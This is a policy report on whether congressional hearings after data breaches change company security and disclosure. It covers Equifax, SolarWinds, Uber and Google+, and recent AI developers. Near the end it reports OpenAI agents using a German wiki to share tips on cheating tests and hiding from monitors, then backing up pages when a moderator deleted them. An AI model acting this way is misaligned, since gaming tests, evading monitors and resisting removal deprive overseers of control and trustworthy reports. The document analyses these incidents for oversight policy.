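Equifax is one of the three main American credit bureaus, which collect records of people's borrowing and sell credit reports to lenders. On 7 September 2017 it announced that hackers had stolen personal data on 143 million people, a count it later raised to 148 million. Richard Smith, its chief executive for 12 years, retired later that month. He testified before a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on 3 October, and before several other committees that autumn.

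He mainly contributed a timeline of who knew what. The dates below come from the transcript, *Oversight of the Equifax Data Breach* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2019).

| Date in 2017 | What happened at Equifax |
|---|---|
| March | Staff failed to install a security update, and a scanner missed the flaw |
| 29–30 July | The security team noticed suspicious activity and shut down the affected website |
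| 31 July | Smith learned of it |
| 2 August | Equifax hired outside investigators and told the FBI |
| 15 August | Smith asked for a briefing |
| 22–24 August | Smith told the lead director, then the full board |
| 7 September | Equifax told the public |

Smith, the chief executive of a company that sold personal data, had waited two weeks to ask for a briefing on a possible theft of that data. Asked about the delay, he said that staff routinely dealt with suspicious activity and that investigators took weeks to work out what the hackers had taken.

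Members learned less about the cause of the breach. They already knew about the missing update and mentioned it in their opening statements. According to eWeek, Smith added that one person had failed to alert the right teams.

Equifax's chief information officer and chief security officer, who would have been better-placed witnesses than Smith, did not testify. The subcommittee's chair, Robert Latta, noted that both had announced their retirements soon after the breach became public and had not been available for questions. Members also sent Smith written questions after the hearing. In the official record, printed in 2019, the committee said it had still not received his answers.

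The House Oversight Committee found out more through a slower inquiry into the Equifax breach, which began on 14 September 2017 and took 14 months. According to *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), the committee reviewed over 122,000 pages and held transcribed interviews with three former employees. Its Republican staff concluded that the breach was entirely preventable. Equifax had left a digital certificate expired for 19 months, so it could not see the data leaving its network. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, had reported an expired certificate a few months before the committee's report, but the committee showed that more than 300 certificates had lapsed, including 79 used to monitor important parts of the business.

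The report also changed the explanation for the breach. Smith had blamed one person's mistake and a faulty scan, but the committee blamed a management structure in which nobody was clearly responsible for carrying out security policy. That finding reflected much worse on Smith as the former chief executive. The committee reached it through documents and long interviews rather than five-minute rounds of questions.

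Equifax had made most of its visible concessions to consumers before Smith spoke. It had offered everyone free credit monitoring, dropped a clause that would have stopped users of the service from suing, and promised a free lifetime "lock" on its credit files. Frank Pallone, the full committee's senior Democrat, said public outcry had forced the company to make these offers. The hearing may have affected the timing of one disclosure, since publishing a higher victim count the day after Smith testified would have been embarrassing. Fortune's *Former Equifax CEO Apologizes to Congress For Massive Hacking* (2017) reported that Equifax released the results of an outside review the night before the hearing, raising its count of victims to 145.5 million.

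Congress did pass one relevant law, on credit freezes. A freeze stops lenders from seeing a person's file, which makes it harder for a thief to borrow in that person's name. The price used to vary by state, and Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat on the subcommittee, had recently introduced a bill to make freezes free. Federal law has required the three bureaus to do so since 21 September 2018. Orrick's *Free security freezes available nationwide* (2018) explains that the same section of the law also lengthened free fraud alerts to a year and let parents freeze the files of children under 16.

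The hearings probably helped, but the theft of almost half the population's data would have made free credit freezes popular without them. The provision was also easier to pass because it was part of another bill. *Get Free Credit Freezes from Equifax, Experian, TransUnion Starting Sept. 21* (Fleishman, 2018) notes that the act mainly loosened restrictions on banks. A freeze only helps people after a company has lost their data.

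On the eve of the Equifax hearing, Pallone and Jan Schakowsky reintroduced a bill to require strong data security and prompt notice to victims, but Congress did not pass it. Pallone said that the subcommittee had been considering such legislation since at least 2005. Three weeks after the hearing, despite anger at Equifax, the Senate voted 51 to 50 to scrap a new federal rule that would have made it easier for customers to join class actions against financial companies.

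The strongest constraints on Equifax came from a July 2019 settlement. The company agreed to pay at least $575 million, and potentially up to $700 million, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2019). The law firm Willkie (2019) reports that Equifax's board must certify the company's security programme every year for 20 years, and that outsiders must assess it regularly. Equifax also said it was investing $1.25 billion in security and technology.

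The FTC was already investigating Equifax before Smith testified, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs had their own cases, so Congress does not clearly deserve credit for the settlement. EPIC's *Equifax Breach "Entirely Preventable"* (2018) offers some support for crediting Congress, because it complained on the day of the Oversight report that the agencies had promised action and taken none. The committee's findings may have made it harder for the agencies to settle cheaply, but no public evidence shows that they did.

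### SolarWinds, 2021

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in its updates. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the officers used the code to spy on about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The security company FireEye discovered the operation after the spies broke into its own network, and made it public in December.

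On 23 February 2021, the Senate Intelligence Committee heard testimony from SolarWinds chief executive Sudhakar Ramakrishna, Microsoft president Brad Smith, Kevin Mandia of FireEye and George Kurtz of the security company CrowdStrike. The committee had also invited Amazon, whose cloud servers the spies had used in part of the operation, but Amazon declined. Senators from both parties criticised the company publicly, but no subpoena is known to have followed.

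The witnesses explained the attack clearly but revealed little new. Brad Smith's best-known estimate, that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the attack, had already appeared on television. At a House hearing three days later, members asked about the password "solarwinds123", which a researcher had found exposed online and the press had reported in December. SolarWinds' former chief executive, Kevin Thompson, blamed an intern. That claim was new, but it was a poor explanation for the company's failure to control its passwords. In May, Ramakrishna said publicly that blaming the intern had been inappropriate.

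Later reporting cast doubt on a more important answer. Brad Smith told Congress in 2021 that the spies had not exploited a vulnerability in any Microsoft product. In June 2024 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a former Microsoft employee had spent years warning colleagues about a weakness in one of the company's login services, and that the spies had used it once they were inside their victims' networks. Whether the weakness counts as a "vulnerability" is partly a technical question, but a senator in 2021 had little chance of raising it without knowing about the warnings.

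SolarWinds had published a plan to improve its security in January, before either hearing. A House member questioned Microsoft's practice of charging customers extra for detailed security logs, and Brad Smith defended it by saying that Microsoft was a for-profit company. In July 2023 Microsoft announced that it would include more of these logs at no extra cost. By then Chinese spies had broken into officials' email, and the State Department had detected the break-in with logs it had paid extra for. The House member had identified the right problem two years earlier, but the break-in and pressure from the government explain the change much better.

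### How a reporting law followed, and where it stands

SolarWinds is the best evidence that a hearing can lead to a law. FireEye had no general legal duty to tell the government about the break-in, and if it had kept quiet, the operation might have continued for months. Brad Smith told senators that some companies should be required to report such attacks, and Mandia supported confidential reporting to the government. Their support helped because businesses usually tell legislators that reporting rules cost too much.

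The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law 13 months later. It generally requires companies in important sectors such as energy, finance and health care to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. They must report a ransom payment within 24 hours.

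The hearings were only one step on the way to it:

| Date | Step towards the law |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | A commission set up by Congress recommends a national reporting law |
| December 2020 | FireEye reveals the SolarWinds operation |
| February 2021 | The hearings take place |
| May 2021 | A ransomware attack shuts the Colonial Pipeline |
| July 2021 | Leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee introduce a bill with a 24-hour deadline |
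| September 2021 | Leaders of the Senate homeland security committee introduce their own bill, with 72 hours |
| December 2021 | An attempt to attach the measure to the annual defence bill fails |
| 24 February 2022 | Russia invades Ukraine, and officials warn of cyberattacks on American companies |
| 1 March 2022 | The Senate passes a package containing the measure without opposition |
| 15 March 2022 | The president signs CIRCIA as part of a spending law |

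The idea of mandatory reporting predated the breach, and the bill stalled until a war made it urgent. Legislators might well have passed something similar without the hearings. But the hearings let them hear witnesses from companies that would have to obey the new law explain why voluntary reporting was inadequate.

The reporting duties are still not in force. Congress left CISA to decide which companies the law covers and what they must report. The agency published a proposal in April 2024 and estimated that it would apply to about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Companies objected to its cost, scope and overlap with other rules. CISA then missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and a later target of May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026).

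CISA also missed a third target, to finish the rule in September 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and that the review was still under way on 11 November. Lawyers writing in National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expect the rule to take effect in early 2027, six years after the SolarWinds hearings. Until then, most companies outside specially regulated sectors can choose whether to tell CISA about an attack.

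### Colonial Pipeline, 2021: a regulator that did not wait

Colonial Pipeline carries almost half the fuel used on the East Coast. It shut its pipeline on 7 May 2021 after a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Drivers queued for petrol across the south-east.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security as well as airport security, had until then relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines. On 27 May it announced an order requiring operators of important pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours and to have a security coordinator available at all times. It said it was considering further requirements. The announcement came before Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, testified in the Senate on 8 June and in the House on 9 June.

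The hearings therefore cannot have caused the order, although the TSA may have acted partly to avoid criticism from Congress. Few new facts came out at the hearings, either. Blount had already told a newspaper in May about the $4.4 million ransom, and the press had reported that the attackers got in through an old remote-access account with no second login check. In July the TSA issued the stricter order it had been considering.

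If Blount had testified in mid-May, the first order would have looked like an obvious result of the hearing. Even when a hearing does come first, it may not have caused the action that followed, because an agency that already has the legal power to act and faces a visible emergency may have been about to act anyway.

### Change Healthcare, 2024

Change Healthcare processes medical claims and payments for much of the American health system. When ransomware disabled it on 21 February 2024, many pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, and hospitals and doctors went unpaid for weeks. UnitedHealth Group, which owns Change Healthcare, sent nobody to a 16 April House hearing about the attack, but its chief executive, Andrew Witty, testified before the Senate Finance Committee and a House subcommittee on 1 May.

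Witty gave unusually direct answers on two subjects.

Analysts who track cryptocurrency had noticed a payment of about $22 million in early March, and UnitedHealth had admitted on 22 April that it had paid a ransom. Witty confirmed the amount and said that the decision to pay was his. He could not promise that the criminals had kept no copies of the data.

Witty said that the criminals had used stolen login details on 12 February to enter a remote-access portal. The portal did not have multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. The Wall Street Journal had reported this in April, citing an unnamed source. Witty publicly confirmed it in a written statement released shortly before he appeared, and acknowledged at the hearing that company policy required multi-factor authentication on such systems.

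Neither fact was a complete surprise, but Witty's confirmation made both much more useful than leaks. A regulator or a patient suing UnitedHealth could now cite its chief executive's testimony, and no longer had to argue about whether the portal had the protection. Witty underestimated the number of victims, which he put at perhaps a third of Americans. The company's final count was about 190 million people, more than half the population.

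Witty also said that UnitedHealth now had multi-factor authentication on all its internet-facing systems, so by his account the company had closed the gap before he testified. It already had a strong reason to do so, having just suffered one of the most expensive cyberattacks in history. The prospect of the hearing might have made it finish sooner, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

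No law followed. In September 2024 Ron Wyden, who had chaired the Senate hearing, and Mark Warner introduced a bill to set minimum security standards for health companies, but it expired when that Congress ended. In December 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed requiring multi-factor authentication under existing law. The department had announced in December 2023, before the attack, that it planned to update its rules under that law.

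### Microsoft, 2024

In 2023 Chinese spies used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel of officials and outside experts, investigated and concluded in a report published on 2 April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board also revealed that Microsoft had left an unsupported explanation of how the key was stolen on its website for months before correcting it.

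Brad Smith testified about the report before the House Homeland Security Committee on 13 June. He accepted responsibility for every problem the board identified. This avoided a lot of argument, but it also meant the hearing added little to the facts the board had already established.

Microsoft had announced the basic idea of linking executives' pay to security before the hearing, although the hearing is better known for that decision.

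| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Microsoft starts a company-wide security programme |
| 2 April 2024 | The board's report is published |
| 3 May 2024 | Microsoft says that part of its senior leaders' pay will depend on progress in security |
| 9 May 2024 | The committee publicly asks Brad Smith to testify |
| 13 June 2024 | He announces that security will determine one third of the individual-performance part of their bonuses |
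| 1 July 2024 | The new formula takes effect |

The report is therefore the most likely cause of the pay link. The hearing probably explains why Microsoft announced a precise formula on 13 June, since Brad Smith needed something concrete to offer the committee. That effect is modest but useful, because an outsider can check whether a company has applied a one-third share far more easily than whether it has made pay depend on "progress".

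One third of one part of a bonus is a small share of an executive's income. That autumn Microsoft disclosed that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the security failures and received about $5 million, roughly half what he would otherwise have got. His total pay for the year still rose by 63 per cent to $79 million, mostly in shares.

### What researchers have measured

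Five hearings chosen for their fame cannot show what a typical hearing changes. Nobody appears to have published a large study comparing companies that testified after a breach with similar companies that did not. Existing research mainly measures share prices, advertising and the conduct of government agencies.

Two studies of share prices reached opposite results. *Market reactions to non‐market strategy* (Ridge, Ingram and colleagues, 2019) found that a company's shares tended to do better than expected around the time it testified. *A source of new information*, a University of Texas thesis on an earlier period, found that they did worse. *Political costs and strategic corporate communication* (Cuny, Kim and Mehta, 2026) studied where industries advertise after repeated hearings. Two other studies looked at agencies. *Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein, 2018) examined whether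 a hearing stops misconduct from recurring, and *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) examined whether hearings reduce agencies' improper payments.

| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge and colleagues | 622 testimonies by Fortune 500 companies, 2004–2014 | Compared share prices around the testimony with their expected path | Shares rose |
| *A source of new information* | 99 listed companies at 117 hearings on business regulation, 2000–2005 | The same | Shares fell, by 1.6 per cent at most |
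| Cuny and colleagues | 450 testimonies by 213 companies, 2015–2019 | Compared advertising in the areas that committee members represent with advertising elsewhere | The increase was 132 per cent larger in the members' areas |
| Feinstein | Over 14,000 possible subjects of hearings at federal agencies | Compared problems that got a hearing with similar ones that did not | Problems with a hearing were 18.5 per cent less likely to recur |
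| Ban and Hill | Two decades of improper payments by federal agencies | Compared agencies before and after their officials testified | The error rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year |

The share-price results may conflict because the samples differ. Companies often want to testify because it lets them influence a bill, so a sample that includes many such invitations will show better results than a sample of hearings about regulation. But Walton College's *How Investors React to Congressional Testimony* (2019), a summary of the first study, reports that shares rose more when the questioning was hostile. The researchers suggest that investors look into a contentious hearing and often conclude that the company will survive it. If so, investors do not expect a hostile hearing to do much financial harm. Neither study shows whether the companies behaved differently afterwards.

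The advertising study comes closest to measuring companies' conduct. After an industry's companies have testified at least three times in a year, the industry spends an extra $232 on advertising in a county represented by a member of the committee concerned for every extra $100 it spends in a comparable county without one. A 2022 draft of the paper, *Political Costs and Strategic Corporate Communication* (Cuny, Kim and Mehta), reports that the effect was stronger when a chief executive testified and when members used more hostile language. Companies plainly spend money in response to hearings, but this money goes on reassuring voters. The study did not test whether the advertising worked or whether the companies also fixed the problem.

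Congressional pressure also appears to have done little to lower drug prices. Over two years, committees issued more than a dozen subpoenas to drug makers and questioned executives in public for over 16 hours. *Report finds pressure from Congress does not budge drug prices* (Faulkner, 2016) describes a subsequent Associated Press review of 30 drugs that had come under scrutiny. The list prices of five had fallen, but most had not changed. The review had no comparison group, so some prices might have risen further without the hearings. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Hearing ups pressure on drugmakers' prices* cites research that found drug makers held back increases when the Clinton administration was considering price regulation, so a credible threat of new rules may have more influence than a hearing.

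The results for agencies are more encouraging, but hearings probably have less effect on companies. Congress sets an agency's budget and can rewrite its powers, but it has no such control over Microsoft without passing a law. Even for agencies, the effect can be small. The average rate of improper payments was 5.9 per cent in 2021, so a fall of 0.1 points a year makes little difference, and one of Ban and Hill's alternative methods showed no clear effect.

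Ban and Hill also noticed that reported errors tended to rise at first, probably because officials started looking harder for them. The same could happen after a hearing on AI. A developer that reports more break-ins the following year may only have become better at finding them, as Anthropic's discovery of a fourth incident suggests.

### Which effect has the best support

The record best supports the claim that hearings bring out facts. Smith's timeline and Witty's account of the ransom are good examples, and each man described decisions he had personally made or delayed. Hearings were less productive when a witness described other people's work, as Thompson did with the intern, or when investigators had already published a thorough report. The Equifax investigation also shows that deeper facts may come out only if a committee goes on to collect documents and interview staff.

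The evidence that hearings change companies' security is weak. In all four main cases, the company had announced its most relevant improvements before its witness testified, and the breach was usually reason enough to make them. Hearings were more effective at getting companies to make vague commitments specific, as Microsoft did with its commitment on bonuses. This seems most likely when the company has already admitted fault and needs something to offer.

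New laws are the rarest result of these hearings, though potentially the most important. Free credit freezes and CIRCIA both began as specific proposals and passed as part of larger bills. CIRCIA also had support from companies it would affect, and two further crises sustained interest in it. Congress did not pass general data security rules after Equifax, though it had considered them for more than a decade.

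The Senate hearing on OpenAI's agents largely missed the most achievable of these results, because none of its witnesses could explain the company's decisions. Hawley's liability bill would be harder to achieve, since it would need support from outside his subcommittee and would have to be attached to a larger bill. If CIRCIA is a guide, it would then be several years before anyone had to comply.

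## Whether the prospect of testifying makes companies disclose more or less

Congress questioned Equifax and UnitedHealth about breaches that were already public. A company that discovers a breach itself can still keep quiet, and the chance of a hearing may affect whether it does. People disagree about whether hearings will encourage or discourage early disclosure.

### The two arguments

The case that hearings encourage disclosure goes like this:

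1. A hidden incident will probably come out.
2. Congress treats a company worse for hiding an incident than for admitting one.
3. The people who decide whether to disclose expect to bear that cost.
4. They therefore publish early.

The opposing case also has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Committees call the companies that disclose and leave the silent ones alone.
2. Testifying is costly, because it produces evidence for lawsuits and material for headlines.
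3. Executives think about those costs before they disclose anything.
4. They therefore say less, or say it later.

Both arguments can be partly right, because a hearing can increase the harm to a company from admitting an incident as well as the harm from being caught hiding one. Suppose admitting an incident does a company 10 units of harm and being caught does 30. The company is better off hiding the incident if the chance of exposure is below one in three. If committees treat companies that come forward harshly, so that admitting does 15 units of harm, hiding is better whenever the chance is below one in two. If they also double the harm from being caught, to 60, that threshold drops to one in four. So the effect of hearings depends on how differently Congress treats companies that come forward and companies that are caught, and on how likely executives think exposure is.

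### The Google+ memo

In March 2018 Google found that a bug in its social network, Google+, had let outside developers read users' private profile details, such as birth dates and email addresses, since 2015. Google kept only two weeks of access records, so it could not tell how many developers had misused the data. It estimated that the bug had exposed hundreds of thousands of people.

The fullest account comes from *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021), an opinion by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court in a lawsuit by shareholders of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Because the case was at an early stage, the judges had to assume that the shareholders' factual allegations were true.

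Facebook was then in trouble because a research firm, Cambridge Analytica, had harvested its users' data. Around April, Google's legal and policy staff wrote in a memo that disclosing the bug would probably bring Google into the spotlight "alongside or even instead of Facebook". They added that disclosure "almost guarantees" that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would testify before Congress. The shareholders alleged that Pichai read the memo and approved a plan to keep the bug secret, partly to avoid testifying.

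The memo is unusually direct evidence that a company's advisers saw a hearing as one of the drawbacks of disclosure. It is less certain that this concern changed the decision. Gizmodo noted that a person familiar with Google's thinking had told the Wall Street Journal that the memo "wasn't a factor in the decision" and reflected internal disagreements. That person may have wanted to protect Google, but the memo alone proves only that staff expected a hearing and that they also expected regulators to take an interest.

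Google's case shows that Congress may ask a company to testify even if it has disclosed no incident. In the spring of 2018, when the bug was still secret, Senator Chuck Grassley asked Google to testify about data security. Grassley said that Pichai declined because, in Google's view, the Facebook affair did not involve it. The senators wanted to discuss outside developers' access to users' data, so they might well have asked a question that Pichai could not answer honestly without revealing the bug. The invitation was voluntary, so he could avoid such a question by declining.

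Google kept the bug secret for about six months, until the Journal published the story on 8 October 2018 and Google announced it the same day. In a letter released by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2018), Grassley complained that Google had known about the bug since March. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Leaders Seek Google+ Memo on Vulnerability*, three Republican senators asked Google to provide the memo, explain why it had not told their committee, and disclose any similar incidents it had kept quiet.

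Hiding the bug clearly annoyed Congress, but it is hard to show that it hurt Google much more than disclosing it would have. Alphabet's share price fell by $53 two days after the article, but technology shares fell sharply across the market that day. Google eventually agreed to pay shareholders $350 million, a little over 1 per cent of Alphabet's 2018 profit (Reuters, *Google to pay $350 million to settle shareholders' data privacy lawsuit*, 2024). Hiding the bug had also kept Google out of the news at the height of the Facebook scandal.

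Pichai testified even though Google had kept the first Google+ bug secret. Two weeks before that bug became public, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Is Going to Capitol Hill After All* (Detrick, 2018) reported that he would appear before a House committee after the November election to discuss subjects including privacy, China and alleged political bias. *Google+ bug impacting 52.5M users announced day before CEO testifies in Congress* (The Sociable, 2018) reported that Google announced a second bug, affecting 52.5 million users, the day before he testified in December. A software update had introduced that bug only in November.

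Google took a few weeks to disclose the second bug, after hiding the first for half a year. The approaching hearing was probably one reason, since Pichai would otherwise have testified while Google was hiding another bug. But Google had also just been caught hiding the first one, and new European rules required companies to report breaches of personal data within 72 hours. The two cases suggest that executives have a reason to delay disclosures that might cause a hearing, but to hurry once a hearing is scheduled.

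### Uber's hidden breach

In October 2016, hackers downloaded data on about 57 million Uber riders and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over a similar breach in 2014, and Uber's chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, had recently testified to the agency about how the company encrypted data. According to the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), Sullivan and his team knew that the new breach would "play very badly" because of what Uber had told the FTC.

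Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outside researchers for reporting flaws. The hackers signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research. For a year, Uber told neither the FTC nor the people whose data it had lost about the theft.

Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, in the autumn of 2017. Sullivan gave him a misleading account of the breach, but Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach on 21 November. The FTC then withdrew from a settlement it had reached with Uber and prepared a stricter one. A jury later convicted Sullivan of obstruction and of concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*.

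Sullivan's position shows how earlier testimony can make disclosure harder, because new facts may contradict what the witness said. Nothing in the court's account suggests that he was worried about Congress, but an AI executive who assures a committee that the company has found every break-in by its models would be in a similar position if the company later found another.

The case also weakens the premise that people who hide an incident expect to be punished for it. Travis Kalanick, the chief executive in 2016, knew of the agreement with the hackers but had left the job before it became public. Khosrowshahi could disclose the breach with little risk to himself because he had played no part in hiding it. Sullivan was punished, but by a criminal court.

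Congress got involved only after Uber had disclosed the breach. Four Republican senators wrote to Khosrowshahi in late November 2017. Uber briefed their staff on 4 December, and Khosrowshahi replied in writing a week later. A commerce subcommittee held a public hearing on 6 February 2018. Its chair, Jerry Moran, wanted to know why Uber had not told the people affected.

Uber sent John Flynn, its chief information security officer. According to the printed record of the hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Data Security and Bug Bounty Programs* (2019), Flynn said that the hackers had found login details in code on a private GitHub page and that it had been wrong not to disclose the breach earlier. But he had led the technical repairs and not dealt with the hackers, so he was poorly placed to explain the secrecy. Khosrowshahi had already written that Uber did not know why the two employees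 responsible had failed to report the breach. Much more about their reasons emerged later in the criminal case.

### What AI developers did

Thirteen days after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign in 2025, the House Homeland Security Committee asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* reported that the committee also invited the heads of Google Cloud and Quantum XChange, which had no such incident, so the timing is only limited evidence that disclosure leads to an invitation.

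The friendly hearing also did Anthropic little harm, and the company disclosed four more incidents in 2026, so the invitation evidently did not stop it from disclosing. This is only weak evidence about harder cases, because a company whose product Chinese spies have abused is a sympathetic witness, unlike one whose own model has broken into somebody's database.

Hearings had little to do with the order of disclosures in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its logs, and Meta's confirmation came after a news report. Like Google in 2018, Anthropic found a problem while a competitor was in trouble. But Anthropic could no longer count on secrecy because it had outside victims to notify, while Google had a better chance of keeping its bug secret because it had fixed it and knew of no misuse.

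OpenAI's silence about its agents' activity on a German website is the best evidence from the AI industry for the argument that the prospect of testifying makes companies disclose less. From May 2026, the agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant site for programmers, to swap tips on cheating in tests and hiding from monitors. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents created backups. Seetharaman and Satter reported on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks but kept it quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack.

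By then Congress had been asking about other incidents for almost a month. When Sam Altman visited lawmakers in July, a reporter asked whether OpenAI might have hacked other systems, and he replied, "I mean there could be, yeah," according to The Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*. House Democrats asked the company a more precise version of the question in August. Casar (2026) was still asking for an answer on 2 September, two days before outside researchers supplied part of it.

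Questions from Congress therefore did not get OpenAI to disclose the incident, but that does not show that fear of a hearing kept it secret. OpenAI had no general duty under US law to publish it. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, the company said that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and resembled behaviour it had already disclosed. OpenAI was also facing lawyers, journalists and state investigators, any of whom might have made it cautious.

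Congress became tougher once the incident was public. OpenAI acknowledged it the next day and said its disclosure practices "need to expand", according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Four days later, Josh Hawley opened his investigation, citing "new, disturbing evidence", Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported. Pat Ryan, a House Democrat from New York, said OpenAI had refused to tell him and Casar about similar cases. He promised hearings if Democrats won the House, which they have since done.

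It remains unclear how likely a hidden incident is to come out. Those at Google, Uber and OpenAI all did, but nobody can study the ones that stayed hidden. In August The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* argued that companies kept the initiative because they were always the first to disclose. Researchers proved that wrong within a month, helped by the fact that the agents had written their messages on a public website. If the only evidence of a break-in is in a developer's own logs, it will stay hidden unless a victim notices or an employee talks.

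### How lawyers shape what a company discloses

Lawyers influence what a company discloses long before anyone testifies. A company has a reason to let lawyers run its investigation from the start, because attorney-client privilege may then protect their analysis from disclosure. Outsiders may find the logs hard to interpret without that analysis.

Lawyers also have reason to discourage candid memos. Google's memo leaked, senators demanded a copy and shareholders based a lawsuit on it. An adviser who studies that episode might conclude that Google should have disclosed the bug, or only that it should not have written the memo.

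A more serious problem arises if legal caution limits the investigation itself. Four people told Seetharaman and Satter that legal advisers were among those at OpenAI who resisted a wider inquiry into its agents' activity. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged investigation. If the four were right, OpenAI would have known less about its own models and could not have told Congress about activity it hadn't looked for.

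Testimony can help plaintiffs, so lawyers prefer short answers or none. In his letter to the senators, Khosrowshahi declined to comment on other legal proceedings. Marten Mickos, then chief executive of HackerOne, which handled Uber's payment to the hackers, told the 2018 hearing that legal proceedings prevented him from discussing many aspects of the breach.

Avoiding a hearing denies a company's opponents sworn answers, but it does not prevent lawsuits, because plaintiffs rarely need a hearing before they sue. Rhode Island, acting for its state pension fund, sued Alphabet three days after the Journal's article and two months before Pichai testified. The group that sued OpenAI the day before Hawley's hearing alleged a breach of California's computer-access law, according to Liu. OpenAI had by then published a long account of the attack.

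Publicly traded companies also must not omit a fact if the omission makes their other statements misleading, though they don't have to publish everything that might interest investors. Alphabet had warned investors that a security failure could damage its business, and in April and July 2018 it told them that its risks had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit held that shareholders had plausibly alleged that this was misleading, because the company described a risk that had already occurred as only a possibility. The court reached this conclusion even though Alphabet had fixed the bug before making the 2018 statements.

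The same opinion shows why lawyers like vague language. In April 2018 a Google executive assured Grassley in a letter that the company was committed to protecting users' data. The court found such statements too general to support a claim. The shareholders also complained that Google's leaders had skipped a Senate hearing that September, leaving an empty chair beside the witnesses from Facebook and Twitter. The judges answered that failing to appear is not a statement. A company can therefore limit its liability to shareholders by writing to Congress in general terms and declining to testify.

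OpenAI has not yet had to file quarterly reports of this kind. Altman said in September that the company would not list its shares until 2027, according to WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Once listed, OpenAI would find it hard to warn investors that its agents might escape without mentioning that they already had. That should lead it to disclose some incidents, but Altman's lawyers would also worry about how his answers at a hearing might affect the share price.

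### Proposed remedies

**Protected reporting** lets a company tell an agency about an incident in confidence and limits how plaintiffs can use the report. CIRCIA includes such protections. At the Uber hearing, Mickos asked Congress for related legal protection for researchers who report flaws in good faith and for companies that run programmes to receive those reports.

A company could use the protection to hide an incident. Uber tried something similar when it passed off a data theft as security research. Congress could reduce this risk by protecting only the report, so that courts and committees could still obtain the logs, and by denying protection to a company that lied or waited too long to report.

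**Closed briefings before open hearings** let engineers discuss unfixed flaws and help staff prepare better questions. Uber's briefing took place two months before its hearing. But a company may offer private meetings as a substitute for testifying. OpenAI held dozens of private meetings with members of Congress but sent nobody to Hawley's hearing. To reduce this risk, a chair could set the hearing date first, which would also give the company a deadline for any disclosures it would rather make itself.

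**Whistleblower protection** makes it harder for an employer to punish someone who reports a hidden incident. It would make secrets more likely to come out, and the assumption that they do is the weakest part of the optimistic argument. People familiar with the matter helped Reuters establish what OpenAI had known about the German website. Many existing laws protect only people who report illegal conduct, and keeping an AI incident quiet is often legal. In 2025 Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI workers who report serious security weaknesses or violations of the law.

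Employees might reveal working methods of attack, although Congress could deal with that by protecting reports to officials but not posts on social media. Managers might also tell fewer colleagues about incidents, which would be harder to prevent. This secrecy would make leaks rarer, but it would also make it harder for engineers to learn from mistakes.

At the time of the Uber hearing, senators Bill Nelson and Richard Blumenthal were promoting a data security bill with criminal penalties for executives who deliberately hide breaches. Prosecutors convicted Sullivan without such a law, but they could charge him with obstruction because the FTC was already investigating. A developer that hides an incident before any investigation starts faces less legal risk. With criminal penalties, though, managers who fear prison may prefer not to find out what happened.

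The industry itself has proposed **placing outside evaluators inside AI companies**. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to bring in third parties who would report incidents and track safety practices, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the companies for access and want to stay on good terms with them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI also promised a public framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that voluntary disclosure has limits and that Congress or the states should expand the law instead.

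### What would decide between the arguments

The share of known incidents that a company publishes, and how long it takes to publish them, would be more useful evidence than the number of published incidents. That number might rise only because detection improved or models behaved worse. Only someone with access to the company's internal records can work out the share and the delay.

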